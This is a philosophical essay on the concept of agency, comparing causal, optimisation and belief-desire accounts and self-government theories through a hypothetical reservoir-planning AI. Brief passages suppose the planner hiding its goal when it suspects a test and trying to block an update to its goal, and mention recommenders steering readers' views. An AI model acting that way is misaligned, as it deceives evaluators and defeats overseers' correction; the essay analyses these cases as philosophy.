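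The procedure yields one decision, one goal and one agent for the mouse, and no agents for a plain chain of causes in which no mechanism responds to another.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions. Every agent must do the best it can for its goal in every situation, and must never switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to set any mechanism to any rule, and separate agents must have different goals. If a robot assists a human and shares the human's goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this fault and hope to fix it.

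Kenton and colleagues also use the procedure to look for goals that designers did not intend. Some researchers worry that systems which recommend articles will nudge readers towards extreme views, because extreme readers' clicks are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader instead of actual clicks, so that changing the reader's opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such models to past readers' clicks. If readers began responding to articles differently, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which they treat as the sign that a system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

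### How the choice of variables affects the answer

The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the graph. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint and a workshop that uses it to make a thermometer, which then reads correctly or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if she leaves out the reading, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each answer is sensible for its own graph, since somebody did decide to make the thermometer and somebody did draw the blueprint to get it.

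The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. Some learning programs have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor adapts to the critic's predictions, and the critic adapts to how accurate those predictions are, so a detailed graph of the program contains two agents, while a coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward. A co-author of *Discovering Agents*, replying to comments on an online summary of the paper, expects at least one agent to remain after this kind of simplification, even when the number changes, but has no results on the question yet.

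As with the predictive measures, though, experimenters who agree on the variables and on how to change them should get the same answer.

### Thermostats, reflexes and the processes that made them

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because its rule for reacting to temperature stays the same when the rule's effects are reversed.

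But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

The same reasoning applies to living things. One commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that fights is acting on a wish to save its queen. The co-author replied that both behaviours would have been different if evolution had happened in a different world, so both inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He contrasts them with "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. A human qualifies because it can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably doesn't. The distinction is useful, although he describes his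 thoughts on it as half-developed. A bacterium that always swims towards sugar would presumably keep doing so if the sugar became poisonous, but its descendants might stop over many generations, so the lineage adapts more clearly than the cell. A company can adapt without generations of evolution, for example by changing its prices within a week.

### Whether a frozen policy can be an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program by strengthening the actions that lead to reward. Engineers often freeze the resulting policy before they use it. If someone then swaps the effects of two buttons, the program will keep pressing the one that used to work. If the engineers had swapped them before training, it would have learned to press the other one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but say that the frozen policy generally is not one.

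On this view, a chess program that no longer learns is not an agent by itself, which is surprising if it beats strong players from positions it has never seen. Kenton and colleagues say that someone trying to detect goal-directed behaviour will often need to consider the process that created a system as well as the system itself. They don't mean that such programs are harmless or aimless. An observer who follows this advice treats the chess program and its training as one agent, and can still expect the program to play to win.

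Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what the observer takes its policy to be. Kenton and colleagues discuss a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Its code never changes, but its choice in the second round depends on what it won in the first. They treat its rule for each round as a policy that adapts, so their procedure identifies an agent. If they had defined the policy as the whole program across all rounds, they would have found nothing that adapts. A mouse might also fail to count as an agent if the observer took its policy to be the fixed process by which its brain learns.

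A language model can learn within a conversation even though developers commonly leave its numerical weights unchanged while people use it. Suppose a coding assistant discovers from an error message that its usual command for saving files now deletes them, and it uses a different command for the rest of the conversation. Its weights are the same, but its policy (its rule for choosing actions) has changed because the consequences of the command changed. By the standard that Kenton and colleagues apply to the bandit algorithm, the assistant has adapted.

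MacDermott, Fox and colleagues take a similar position in *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up to *Discovering Agents* that shares several of its authors. They borrow Dennett's four levels of adaptation, which are evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They place language models at the last and highest level, partly because users can teach them "some things in the prompt". The word "some" is important because an assistant may adapt to a changed command but not to a changed deadline, so one success doesn't show that it adapts in general. It may also have learned in training to avoid any command that someone describes as dangerous, whatever the effects. To help tell the difference, the experimenter could use the fourth step of the procedure and tell the assistant that it is working in a rehearsal where no command affects any file. An assistant that avoided the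 command only to protect the files would then have no reason to avoid it.

In a comment on the summary of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that the paper's method assumes policies stay fixed within a single interaction, whereas people and other reflective agents can change their policy after one event. The objection holds for the formal procedure, which allows no arrow from an ordinary event to a mechanism and stops with an error if it finds one. The bandit example suggests a partial remedy of dividing the interaction into shorter rounds and letting the policy change between them. The reservoir planner's response to the court ruling would then count as an adaptation between one day and the next. But a court blocks a particular dam only once, so an observer could not collect many rounds of data.

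### Feedback and optimising systems

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has an older account of agency based on adaptation. Kenton and colleagues summarise Ashby (1956) and Wiener (1961) as holding that an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. They say their own definition could be an alternative to this view or a more precise version of it, depending on what "adapts" means. An ordinary thermostat counts as an agent if adapting means correcting any error, because it responds when the room drifts from the set temperature, but not if the rule for making corrections must itself respond to its results. A thermostat that detected the room getting colder whenever it called for heat, and reversed its own switch, would count as an agent in both senses.

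In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) identifies optimisation by its result rather than by what produces it. He defines an optimising system as a part of the world that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Builders putting up a house, together with their materials and site, are an optimising system. If someone removed a few walls overnight, the builders would put them back the next day. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push sends it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one. A bottle cap isn't one either, because it keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to bring back water that has escaped.

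A ball in a valley counts as an optimising system, although a weak one. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. If a robot lifts the ball over barriers, the system can withstand many more disturbances. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees.

Flint also measures how far one can separate the thing that optimises from the thing it acts on. A robot moving a vase is easy to separate from the vase. A tree regrows from its stump if someone cuts it down, but he argues that it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Even its DNA can do nothing without the cells around it. He thinks that people look for a central mind with intentions because they believe they have one, and that human minds are less centralised than people suppose.

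Flint therefore deliberately draws no line between agent and environment. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a person's liver is an optimiser, even though the person may be unable to earn money without it, just as it is a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues regard the missing line as a gap. Flint does offer one clue: a tiny change to a robot's memory can redirect the whole system to a new target, while no tiny change will do that for a ball in a valley. Kenton and colleagues reply that changing almost any variable alters the outcome somehow, so it isn't clear how this clue would identify the decisions in a causal graph.

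A review published below Flint's essay argues that agency is optimisation plus learning, meaning that an agent can reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This would exclude the ball, which rolls downhill whatever is at the bottom, and it brings Flint's account close to that of Kenton and colleagues. Their definition is more useful to someone who needs to know which machine to switch off, because it is meant to locate the decisions. Flint's is better suited to cases like the tree, where there may be no separate decision-maker.

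### Testing the reservoir planner

The reservoir planner satisfies both accounts as long as its plans respond to new information. In Flint's terms, the river basin and the planner together tend towards a full reservoir from many starting points, and a blocked dam only changes how they get there. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the planner's policy depends on what its purchases will lead to. It would buy its clay elsewhere if engineers showed it that clay from the quarry dissolves in water. If they showed it that the reservoir would drain completely in year twenty-nine whatever it did, it would stop building the dam, which would show that it valued the dam only as a means.

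Neither test requires hesitation, regret or inner conflict. The causal procedure's assumptions fit the planner better than they fit most people. Someone who is torn between two equally good jobs and changes her mind every morning breaks the assumption that agents never switch without a reason. An experimenter who had just changed something could mistake one of her switches for a response to that change.

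The experimenter can also use the test to study distant goals without waiting thirty years. She changes what the planner expects and then looks at what it buys now. This works only if the planner believes what she tells it. If it suspects that the rigged gauge is a test, it may keep pumping to hide that its only goal is a high reading.

Running the whole procedure on a real system would take a very large number of experiments. The co-author estimates that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, though he says he hasn't considered this in detail. His estimate seems to count only the pairs of variables, but the basic version of the second step also tests each pair under every setting of the other variables. Ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms make 380 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had only two settings, each pair could require 2^18 comparisons, or about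 100 million in total. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist for some kinds of graph. Each comparison must also run for enough rounds for the system to finish learning, and if the agent is a training process, the experimenter must retrain the system each time. This may be practical for a simulated mouse, but not for a river basin.

The co-author accepts that no program can yet list all the agents in an environment. He values the definition mainly because it specifies an experiment that someone could run in principle, so people who disagree about a system have to say what they expect it to do when its actions stop working.

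## The view that agents must have beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers of action usually start by asking how something a person does differs from something that merely happens to her. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong introduces this question by contrasting a woman who raises her hand to greet a friend with a researcher who makes the same hand rise by sending a magnetic pulse into her brain.

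According to the standard theory of action, an event is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. For the greeting, these are a desire to greet the friend and a belief that raising a hand will do so. Under this theory, a system that behaves exactly like an agent is not one unless such mental states cause its behaviour in the right way.

### Davidson's argument and the climber

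Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He argued that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. He was replying to the many philosophers at the time who thought that a reason explains an action by showing what made it seem worth doing, and that causes play no part in the explanation.

Suppose a man sells his late father's car. He needs the money for rent, and he also knows that the sale will infuriate his brother, which he would enjoy. Either reason would make sense of the sale, but he may have acted on only one. If he sold the car just for the rent, Davidson would say that his need for money caused the sale and his spite did not. Something other than causation might distinguish the two reasons, but Davidson's opponents were left to explain what else it could mean to say that the man sold the car "because"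 he needed the money.

The reservoir planner buys a quarry that will supply clay, but owning it might also stop a farmer from drawing water there. A neighbour who sees only the purchase can't tell which of these considerations led to it. Engineers with access to the planner's internal states could remove the consideration about the farmer and see whether the planner still buys the quarry.

Davidson himself showed in *Freedom to Act* (1973) that having the right mental causes is not enough to make a movement an intentional action. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief have caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this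 a deviant causal chain, and Davidson despaired of specifying in general which causal chains make an action intentional.

One repair is to require that the agent guide the movement as well as start it. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he does nothing, but the car moves under his guidance because he is ready to brake or steer. The climber has no such control over his hand, which would have opened just as suddenly if he had needed to let the rope out slowly to avoid falling himself.

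The climber is also a problem for a crude version of Kenton and colleagues' test. If he had believed that letting go would not help him, the thought would not have frightened him and he would have held on. His letting go therefore depends on what he expects it to lead to, even though it isn't an action. Any test has to check whether the details of a movement fit the purpose, not just whether it occurs.

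Deviant causal chains can occur without nervousness. Suppose the planner works out that it should close a certain sluice, but the calculation overheats a processor and triggers an emergency shutdown that closes every sluice in the basin. The planner's goal and beliefs caused the sluice to close, but the planner did not close it.

### Bratman's case for intentions

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain how people act over time. A woman may rationally want both to see a film tonight and to visit her aunt, but it would be irrational to intend to do both if she knows she has time for only one. Once she intends to see the film, she stops weighing the options unless something new comes up. She works out how to get to the cinema and turns down a dinner at the same hour. Her intention is also more than a belief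 about the future, since she may expect to arrive late without intending to.

Bratman argues that people need such states because they have limited time and attention. They can't think everything through again at every moment, and they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes this account's claim that forming an intention ends deliberation and starts a search for means. It bases its argument on model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of what rewards its actions bring and how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The system plans by using the model to simulate sequences of actions and calculate what to expect from each. In experiments with two successive choices, the first choice depends on which options it is likely to open up and how rewarding they are. Deliberation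 and planning are then a single process, and the system selects ends and means together.

This is a good objection to the order of the steps, but weaker evidence that agents can manage without commitments. The planner could recalculate everything each morning, and it would usually continue with the dam because it already owned the quarry. But contractors need to know in March what it will do in June, and no real computer could compare every possible purchase every day. If the planner stores a plan and ignores options that conflict with it, it has a state that functions as an intention, even if it never feels tempted by those options.

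### What it takes to have a belief

Whether the planner is an agent on the standard theory depends on what counts as a belief or a desire. On a functional reading, anything that functions as a belief is one. The planner's record that a dam is sound is then a belief, because it helps to explain why the planner keeps pumping. An optimiser with a model of the world and a goal therefore has beliefs and desires in this thin sense.

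Several theories of mind support this reading. Dispositionalists, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes them, define belief and desire by what they dispose a system to do, and many think neither can be defined without the other. The paper discusses a computer character, built from a language model by Park and colleagues, that had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, little would unify the character's conversations that day or explain why the party gradually took shape. Interpretationists, whose view is close to Dennett's, attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and doesn't assume that they need consciousness or sentience.

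Other philosophers require much more. According to Elizabeth Anscombe, as Wong summarises her, an action is intentional only if the agent can say, from her own point of view, why she is doing it, even if she hasn't rehearsed the answer. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* similarly holds that someone who acts for a reason is aware of having reasons, even if they aren't foremost in her mind, and knows that she could explain herself. Wong cites John McDowell for the view that action requires reason and that reason requires language. John Searle argued that a computer's states have meaning only because people assign it, and that a state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious.

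Searle's requirements exclude the planner if it is an ordinary computer. Anscombe's is harder to apply, because the planner could easily print "I bought the quarry for its clay". If a separate program wrote that sentence after reading the purchase records, that program would know no more about the planner's reasons than a neighbour who had read the same records. If the planner produced the sentence directly from the state that led it to buy the quarry, a defender of the demanding reading would have to say what further awareness is missing. In either case, the planner's lack of hesitation is irrelevant, because on the demanding reading it fails by not grasping its reasons, and a computer that hesitated could fail in the same way.

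### Butlin on learning what actions lead to

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) thinks the most basic difference between agents and non-agents lies in how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning must connect the thought to the behaviour. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to peck at them selectively. A state of its visual system that indicates red pellets now causes pecking, partly because it indicates them. Dretske treats the state as a belief and the pecking as an action.

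Butlin objects that AlexNet would also count as an agent. AlexNet was an image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it gave an answer for each picture, then adjusted its internal connections according to the correct label. Pictures of pandas produced an internal pattern that came to cause the answer "panda" because the pattern was correlated with pandas. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

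A program that learns a video game by reinforcement is in a different position. Nobody tells it the right move. It sees only the score, and its moves affect which situations it faces next, whereas AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. The program therefore has to learn which moves earn nothing now but make later points possible. One method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. After each move, the program shifts its estimate in the direction of this error:

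error = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for the action just taken)

Here γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing but lets the program open a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first run, the door's estimate rises to 5 and the key's stays at zero. On the second run, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The program will now choose the key over a coin that scores one point and leads to no further points, although picking up the key has never scored anything.

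Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their consequences. This gives different results from Kenton and colleagues' definition. A frozen policy is still an agent for Butlin, because this kind of learning produced it. The program that chooses between slot machines generally isn't one, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A program trained on labelled examples to copy an agent's moves isn't one either, even if it plays identically.

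Butlin's proposal also makes the planner's status depend on its past. The planner is an agent if it learned how river basins work by acting in them, but not if programmers supplied its whole model and it only calculates, because he thinks planning with a ready-made model involves too little autonomy. This is hard to accept, since the two planners could contain the same model, reason in the same way and buy the same quarry.

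Butlin admits that the learning requirement needs more defence. He considers judging systems by how they reason at the moment of action, but replies that neither AlexNet nor the video-game program reasons much before each output, and only one of them is an agent. This comparison shows that an agent can do without such reasoning, but not that a system which does reason from a goal must also have learned. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Butlin gives reasoning a larger role, arguing that learning systems which search ahead through a model can fairly be said to act for reasons.

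*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) addresses systems that look up actions in a learned policy without searching ahead. As its title suggests, it compares them with fast, habitual human thinking. An experienced driver who brakes without deliberating still brakes intentionally, so the lack of a visible reasoning step doesn't by itself rule out intention.

### What a chatbot wants

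Butlin argues that a language model is not an agent if it has only learned to predict the next word of existing text. During that training, its outputs never affect its later inputs, so it can't learn to use them for a purpose. But he thinks a chatbot could act instrumentally if it predicted how a user would respond to each possible reply, judged how good the resulting conversation would be, and chose its reply accordingly. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, so his conclusion about the basic models may not apply to the finished products.

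In their 2024 preprint *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by looking for internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire uses some combination of the two. They argue that the way language models play games suggests the rich plans of action that a psychology of beliefs and desires requires. Games are useful evidence because a long game can show whether a system gives something up now to gain more later, while a single helpful answer reveals little about its aims.

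By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so their output is meaningless. But a person can follow a chatbot's directions to the station and arrive there, which may be a reason to reject one of the premises. Lederman and Mahowald discuss one way to keep the meaning without the intentions, which is that a model's text inherits its meaning from the human writing it learned from. They find this harder to maintain when a model invents a name for something new, because no human writer has used that name for that thing. Attributing beliefs and intentions to the model would solve this problem.

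In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "want" in a way that avoids most of this dispute. In their usage, a system wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards that outcome, as a chess engine steers towards winning. The engine will defend its queen whether or not it feels anything. In this sense, the planner wants a full reservoir.

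One objection is that this sense of "want" leaves out much of what the word usually means. People want things they can do nothing about, such as good weather for a wedding. A stronger want can also keep a weaker one from ever affecting what they do. A more serious objection, on the standard theory, is that wants help cause behaviour, while "it steers reliably towards winning" only describes the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their sense is enough to predict what a system will do. That is true for someone watching the second dam site, but it gives no reason to think that a drought would disappoint the planner.

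### Looking inside and watching from outside

Wong distinguishes two ways to decide whether an artificial system can act. In the architectural approach, which resembles physiology, the researcher starts with clear cases of agents and works out which internal mechanisms make them agents. In the behavioural approach, which resembles fieldwork on an unknown species, the researcher can only watch the system and interact with it. Wong counts the standard theory as architectural because it requires agents to have a faculty of reason.

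Behavioural tests produce too many false positives, as Heider and Simmel's cardboard shapes showed, while architectural tests may reject a mechanism only because it is unfamiliar. Wong therefore recommends using both. Wong thinks researchers would stop calling a system an agent if it passed every behavioural test but they then found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency. Block's machine that looks up its answers seems to be such a case.

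Wong applies both approaches to ChatGPT. In an experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges identified GPT-4 as human 54 per cent of the time and real humans as human 67 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's training by reinforcement learning also suggests that it has goals in some sense. But Wong remained doubtful, partly because such models did poorly on puzzles that require abstraction, such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and in humans a general ability like conversation rests on more specific abilities like these. That evidence is now out of date, because later models, such as OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, did much better on the first version of ARC. Wong's other reason for doubt is that researchers understand how they train these models better than how the trained models work. This reason has more force today, although some researchers report finding plans inside such models.

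### Whether the theory takes adults as its model

Nobody seriously doubts that healthy adults are agents, so philosophers of action have mostly asked which of an adult's movements are actions. Wong points out that these philosophers largely skipped the question of which systems can act at all, and calls it chauvinistic to treat the conditions for adult human agency as the conditions for all agency. A one-year-old who crawls round a chair to reach a toy can't say why she did it. Tyler Burge attributes a primitive kind of agency, which requires no reasons, even to some single-celled organisms, provided that their behaviour is coordinated and comes from the whole organism rather than just one of its parts.

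A defender could reply that the theory is meant to describe only a special kind of agent. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* recommends that AI researchers use "agent" more narrowly, for something that things can be "up to". It makes sense to ask such an agent to justify itself, or to hold it responsible. This is a reasonable use of the word, but a defender who adopts it can no longer claim that the theory explains agency in general. Someone whose valley is about to flood needs to know what the planner will do next, whether or not the planner can be blamed.

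The better reply is to keep the general theory and remove what is specific to adult humans. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, show what remains. Their agents can, to varying degrees:

- represent their surroundings, their own state and the actions open to them;
- have goals or values and direct resources towards them;
- assign expected values to possible actions;
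- choose and start actions on that basis;
- plan sequences of actions and monitor their own progress;
- learn when results differ from what they expected;
- do all this with some independence from outside control.

The capacities Chai and Railton attribute to agents are largely belief, desire and intention, described by what they do. They call these capacities a "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. A sponge larva has a few of them, since it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is another simple case. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people remember how limited it is.

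They associate emotion and self-reflection with more sophisticated agents, but do not settle whether an artificial system would need consciousness to solve problems as flexibly as humans do. They also cite companies as an example, since companies pursue goals and follow or break rules without having a unified psyche or moral emotions.

The reservoir planner has most of these capacities to a high degree, and would have all of them if it learned from its mistakes. The list doesn't include the ability to take sides among one's own desires, which a planner with only one standard would never need.

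## The view that agents must govern their own conflicting motives

The reservoir planner doesn't need the ability to choose between conflicting desires, but a tradition that goes back to Plato treats this ability as central to agency. On the strictest version of this view, a system with no such conflicts to settle is not fully an agent, however well it plans.

### Plato on refusing a drink

In *Republic* IV, Plato asks whether people learn, get angry and crave food with the whole soul or with a different part for each. He relies on the principle that one thing can't do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. If it seems to, it must be more than one thing. A man who stands still while waving his arms has one part at rest and another in motion. An archer who seems to push and pull his bow at once is pushing with one hand and pulling with the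 other.

Some thirsty people refuse to drink. Something in them urges them to drink and something holds them back, so by the principle these must be two things. Plato calls them appetite and reason, because he thinks the refusal comes from calculation. He argues for a third part, spirit, using the story of Leontius, who noticed some corpses at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look but was also disgusted. He covered his face for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Plato concludes that anger can oppose appetite, so spirit must be distinct from appetite. He thinks spirit is also distinct from reason, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

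The argument from thirst doesn't establish that the soul has parts. A man may want a drink because he is thirsty and, because the water is dirty, also not want it. He wants it in one respect and not in another, which the principle allows. He could weigh the two considerations and decline, as the tenant weighed rent against distance. Plato insists that thirst is only for drink, not for good drink, so the man's objection to the dirt must come from something other than thirst. That could be a second consideration without being a second part of his soul.

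Leontius is better evidence that the soul has parts, because he is still angry with his eyes while he is looking, so weighing one desire against the other has not settled the matter for him. Plato's argument is therefore most convincing where there is already inner conflict, and it gives no reason to think that every agent has such conflict. When the planner puts off a purchase to save money for clay, it is more like the man who weighs his thirst against the dirt than like Leontius.

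Plato thinks reason, the best part of the soul, should rule on behalf of the whole, with spirit as its ally. He is not proposing a bargain between parts that can block each other.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt divides a person into levels of desire instead of parts. His essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) appears in Gary Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), which also includes Watson's criticism of it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to want the drug so that he can understand their craving, but who doesn't want to take it. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular desire should be the one that moves a person to act.

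Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants to stop, and he wants to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he has no stake in the outcome of that conflict, so he can neither win nor lose it.

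A wanton can deliberate, wait, and plan how to get what it wants. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, along with very young children and perhaps some adults. His essay is about what makes something a person, and he defines wantons as agents who are not persons, so using his work to argue that a wanton is not an agent goes beyond what he claims.

Watson objects that a second-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority. A man could care as little about which of his second-order desires prevails as the wanton does about which of his cravings prevails. Frankfurt had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a decisive commitment to one desire "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question arises. Watson thinks this gets the explanation backwards, because a second-order desire carries weight only if the person already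 identifies with it. He adds that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might well have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. An engineer could similarly program the planner to prefer being moved by its goal, but it is hard to see how this would make it any more of an agent.

### Making oneself one

Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two accounts of how people come to act. In the Combat Model, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are separate forces that struggle for control. She objects that this leaves out the person. If a person's craving overcomes her resolution, one force inside her has beaten another, but it isn't clear that she has done anything. In the Constitutional Model, which Korsgaard finds in Plato and Kant, the parts have different jobs. Appetite makes a proposal,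 reason decides whether to accept it, and spirit carries out the decision. The action belongs to the person because it comes from her as a whole.

Suppose a hungry crowd breaks into a town's granary and hands out the grain. In another town, the council votes to open the granary, and the same amount of grain reaches the same number of people. Only the second town has given out its grain, because its decision went through the procedure by which the town acts.

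In an earlier essay, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard explains why people need such unity. A person is a collection of parts, dispositions and experiences, but she has only one body, so when her desires conflict she can act on only one of them. Her reasons for thinking of herself as a single agent are practical and don't depend on a theory of what selves are made of. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that people make themselves into unified agents by choosing their actions on principle. Taking effective means to an end makes a person a cause, and acting on a principle she could will for everyone ensures that she, rather than an impulse in her, is the cause.

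The planner doesn't have a single body, and it can pump water in two valleys at once. It has only one budget, though, so it too must choose what to do. But it seems to have been a single agent from the start.

### The argument that a calm system is not an agent

These ideas suggest an argument against the planner, although neither Plato, Frankfurt nor Korsgaard gives it in this form:

1. A system is a full agent only if its behaviour comes from the system as a whole, and not merely from some force inside it.
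2. Behaviour comes from the system as a whole only if the system governs the motives that produce it.
3. Governing one's motives means settling conflicts between them.
4. A system with no inner conflict has no such conflicts to settle.
5. Such a system therefore does not govern its motives, and is not a full agent.

The second premise is open to doubt. Korsgaard herself thinks other animals act, because their instincts make them what they are, and movements their instincts direct are their own. A cat stalking a bird acts as a whole without first deciding which of its motives to endorse.

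The third premise is the weakest, because governing does not require intervening. Frankfurt's driver, who lets his car coast downhill, guides it throughout because he is ready to brake. A town council still governs during a year in which everyone agrees. A more plausible premise is that governing one's motives means being able to settle conflicts if they arise. But then the conclusion no longer follows, because a system can have this ability without ever needing to use it.

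Suppose a faulty update gives the planner a second motive, to spend its whole budget by the end of each year. If the planner can govern its motives, it will notice that the new one leaves it with less water, and will remove it or work around it. If it can't, it will buy useless pipes every December. An observer could not have told which kind of planner it was before the update, because neither kind would have shown any conflict.

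A bacterium that swims towards sugar probably doesn't govern its motives by this revised standard, because nothing in it could overrule the response. A company with a working board does govern its motives, because the board could overrule the departments, even in a year when they all agree.

### Ideals without conflict

The philosophers who wrote most about self-government didn't think the best agents would be in constant conflict. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the self-controlled person from the temperate one. If both turn down a third helping at dinner, the self-controlled person wants it and resists, while the temperate person doesn't want it, because her appetites agree with her reason. Aristotle thinks the temperate person is better, and has no doubt that she chooses her actions.

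A defender of the argument could reply that the temperate person is an agent because she mastered her appetites earlier, through years of practice. Korsgaard makes a related criticism of Aristotle in a 2019 paper on the virtues, arguing that he can't explain moral responsibility because his virtues don't meet her requirement that agents make themselves into the particular agents they are. One way to understand the worry is that if good parents produced the temperate person's harmony, they may deserve the credit for it, although she is still the one who turns down the food.

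Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a holy will, which by its nature wants only what reason requires and so has never had to struggle with conflicting motives. Words like "ought" apply to humans because they may be inclined to do something else. They don't apply to a holy will, such as God's, but Kant still calls it a will, and a perfect one, so his idea of a will doesn't require conflict. This doesn't show that the planner has a will. A holy will is steady because it follows reason, whereas the planner is steady because it has only one standard, which might be foolish.

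Frankfurt said in 1971 that "the enjoyment of freedom comes easily to some", such as people who are kind whenever they want to be, without effort or forethought. He thought that a severe unresolved conflict among someone's second-order desires could destroy them as a person, by paralysing them or leaving them a bystander to whatever moved them. He later called his ideal wholeheartedness. A wholehearted person may still feel a stray temptation, but she isn't divided about whether to side with it.

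Plato's ideal is similar. *Emotion in the Tripartite Soul*, a translation of part of *Republic* IV with an introduction, describes the just soul as one in which each part does its own work without interfering with the others.

These examples are good evidence that agency doesn't require inner conflict, even though humans start with it. If it did, a person would become less of an agent each time she permanently settled a conflict. The temperate person is the most useful example, since Kant's holy will is hard to find and Frankfurt's wholehearted person may still have some conflicting desires.

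### Whether the planner is a wanton

Whether the planner is a wanton depends on how it treats its own goal. Suppose the engineers announce an update that will make it pursue cheap electricity instead of water. If the planner has no representation of its goal, it will keep buying clay until the update arrives. In that case it is a wanton, though one without inner conflict.

If the planner does represent its goal, it may predict that the update will leave less water in the reservoir and try to prevent the update. It would then want its desire for water to keep moving it to act, which is a second-order volition by Frankfurt's definition. Frankfurt doesn't restrict the reasons for which someone forms such a volition, so on a literal reading of his essay this planner isn't a wanton.

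Watson's objection explains why the planner seems to meet this condition too easily. The planner prefers to keep its goal only because keeping it helps achieve that goal. If its programmers had given it the goal of cheap electricity instead, it would have defended that goal in the same way.

The planner isn't clearly wholehearted either. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt describes a wholehearted person as satisfied with her desires, meaning that she has no tendency to change them. He adds that this must come from understanding her own state of mind, not from failing to think about it. The planner can examine its goal, but only by how much water the goal will produce, whereas a woman examining her ambition can consider what it is doing to her children or her health.

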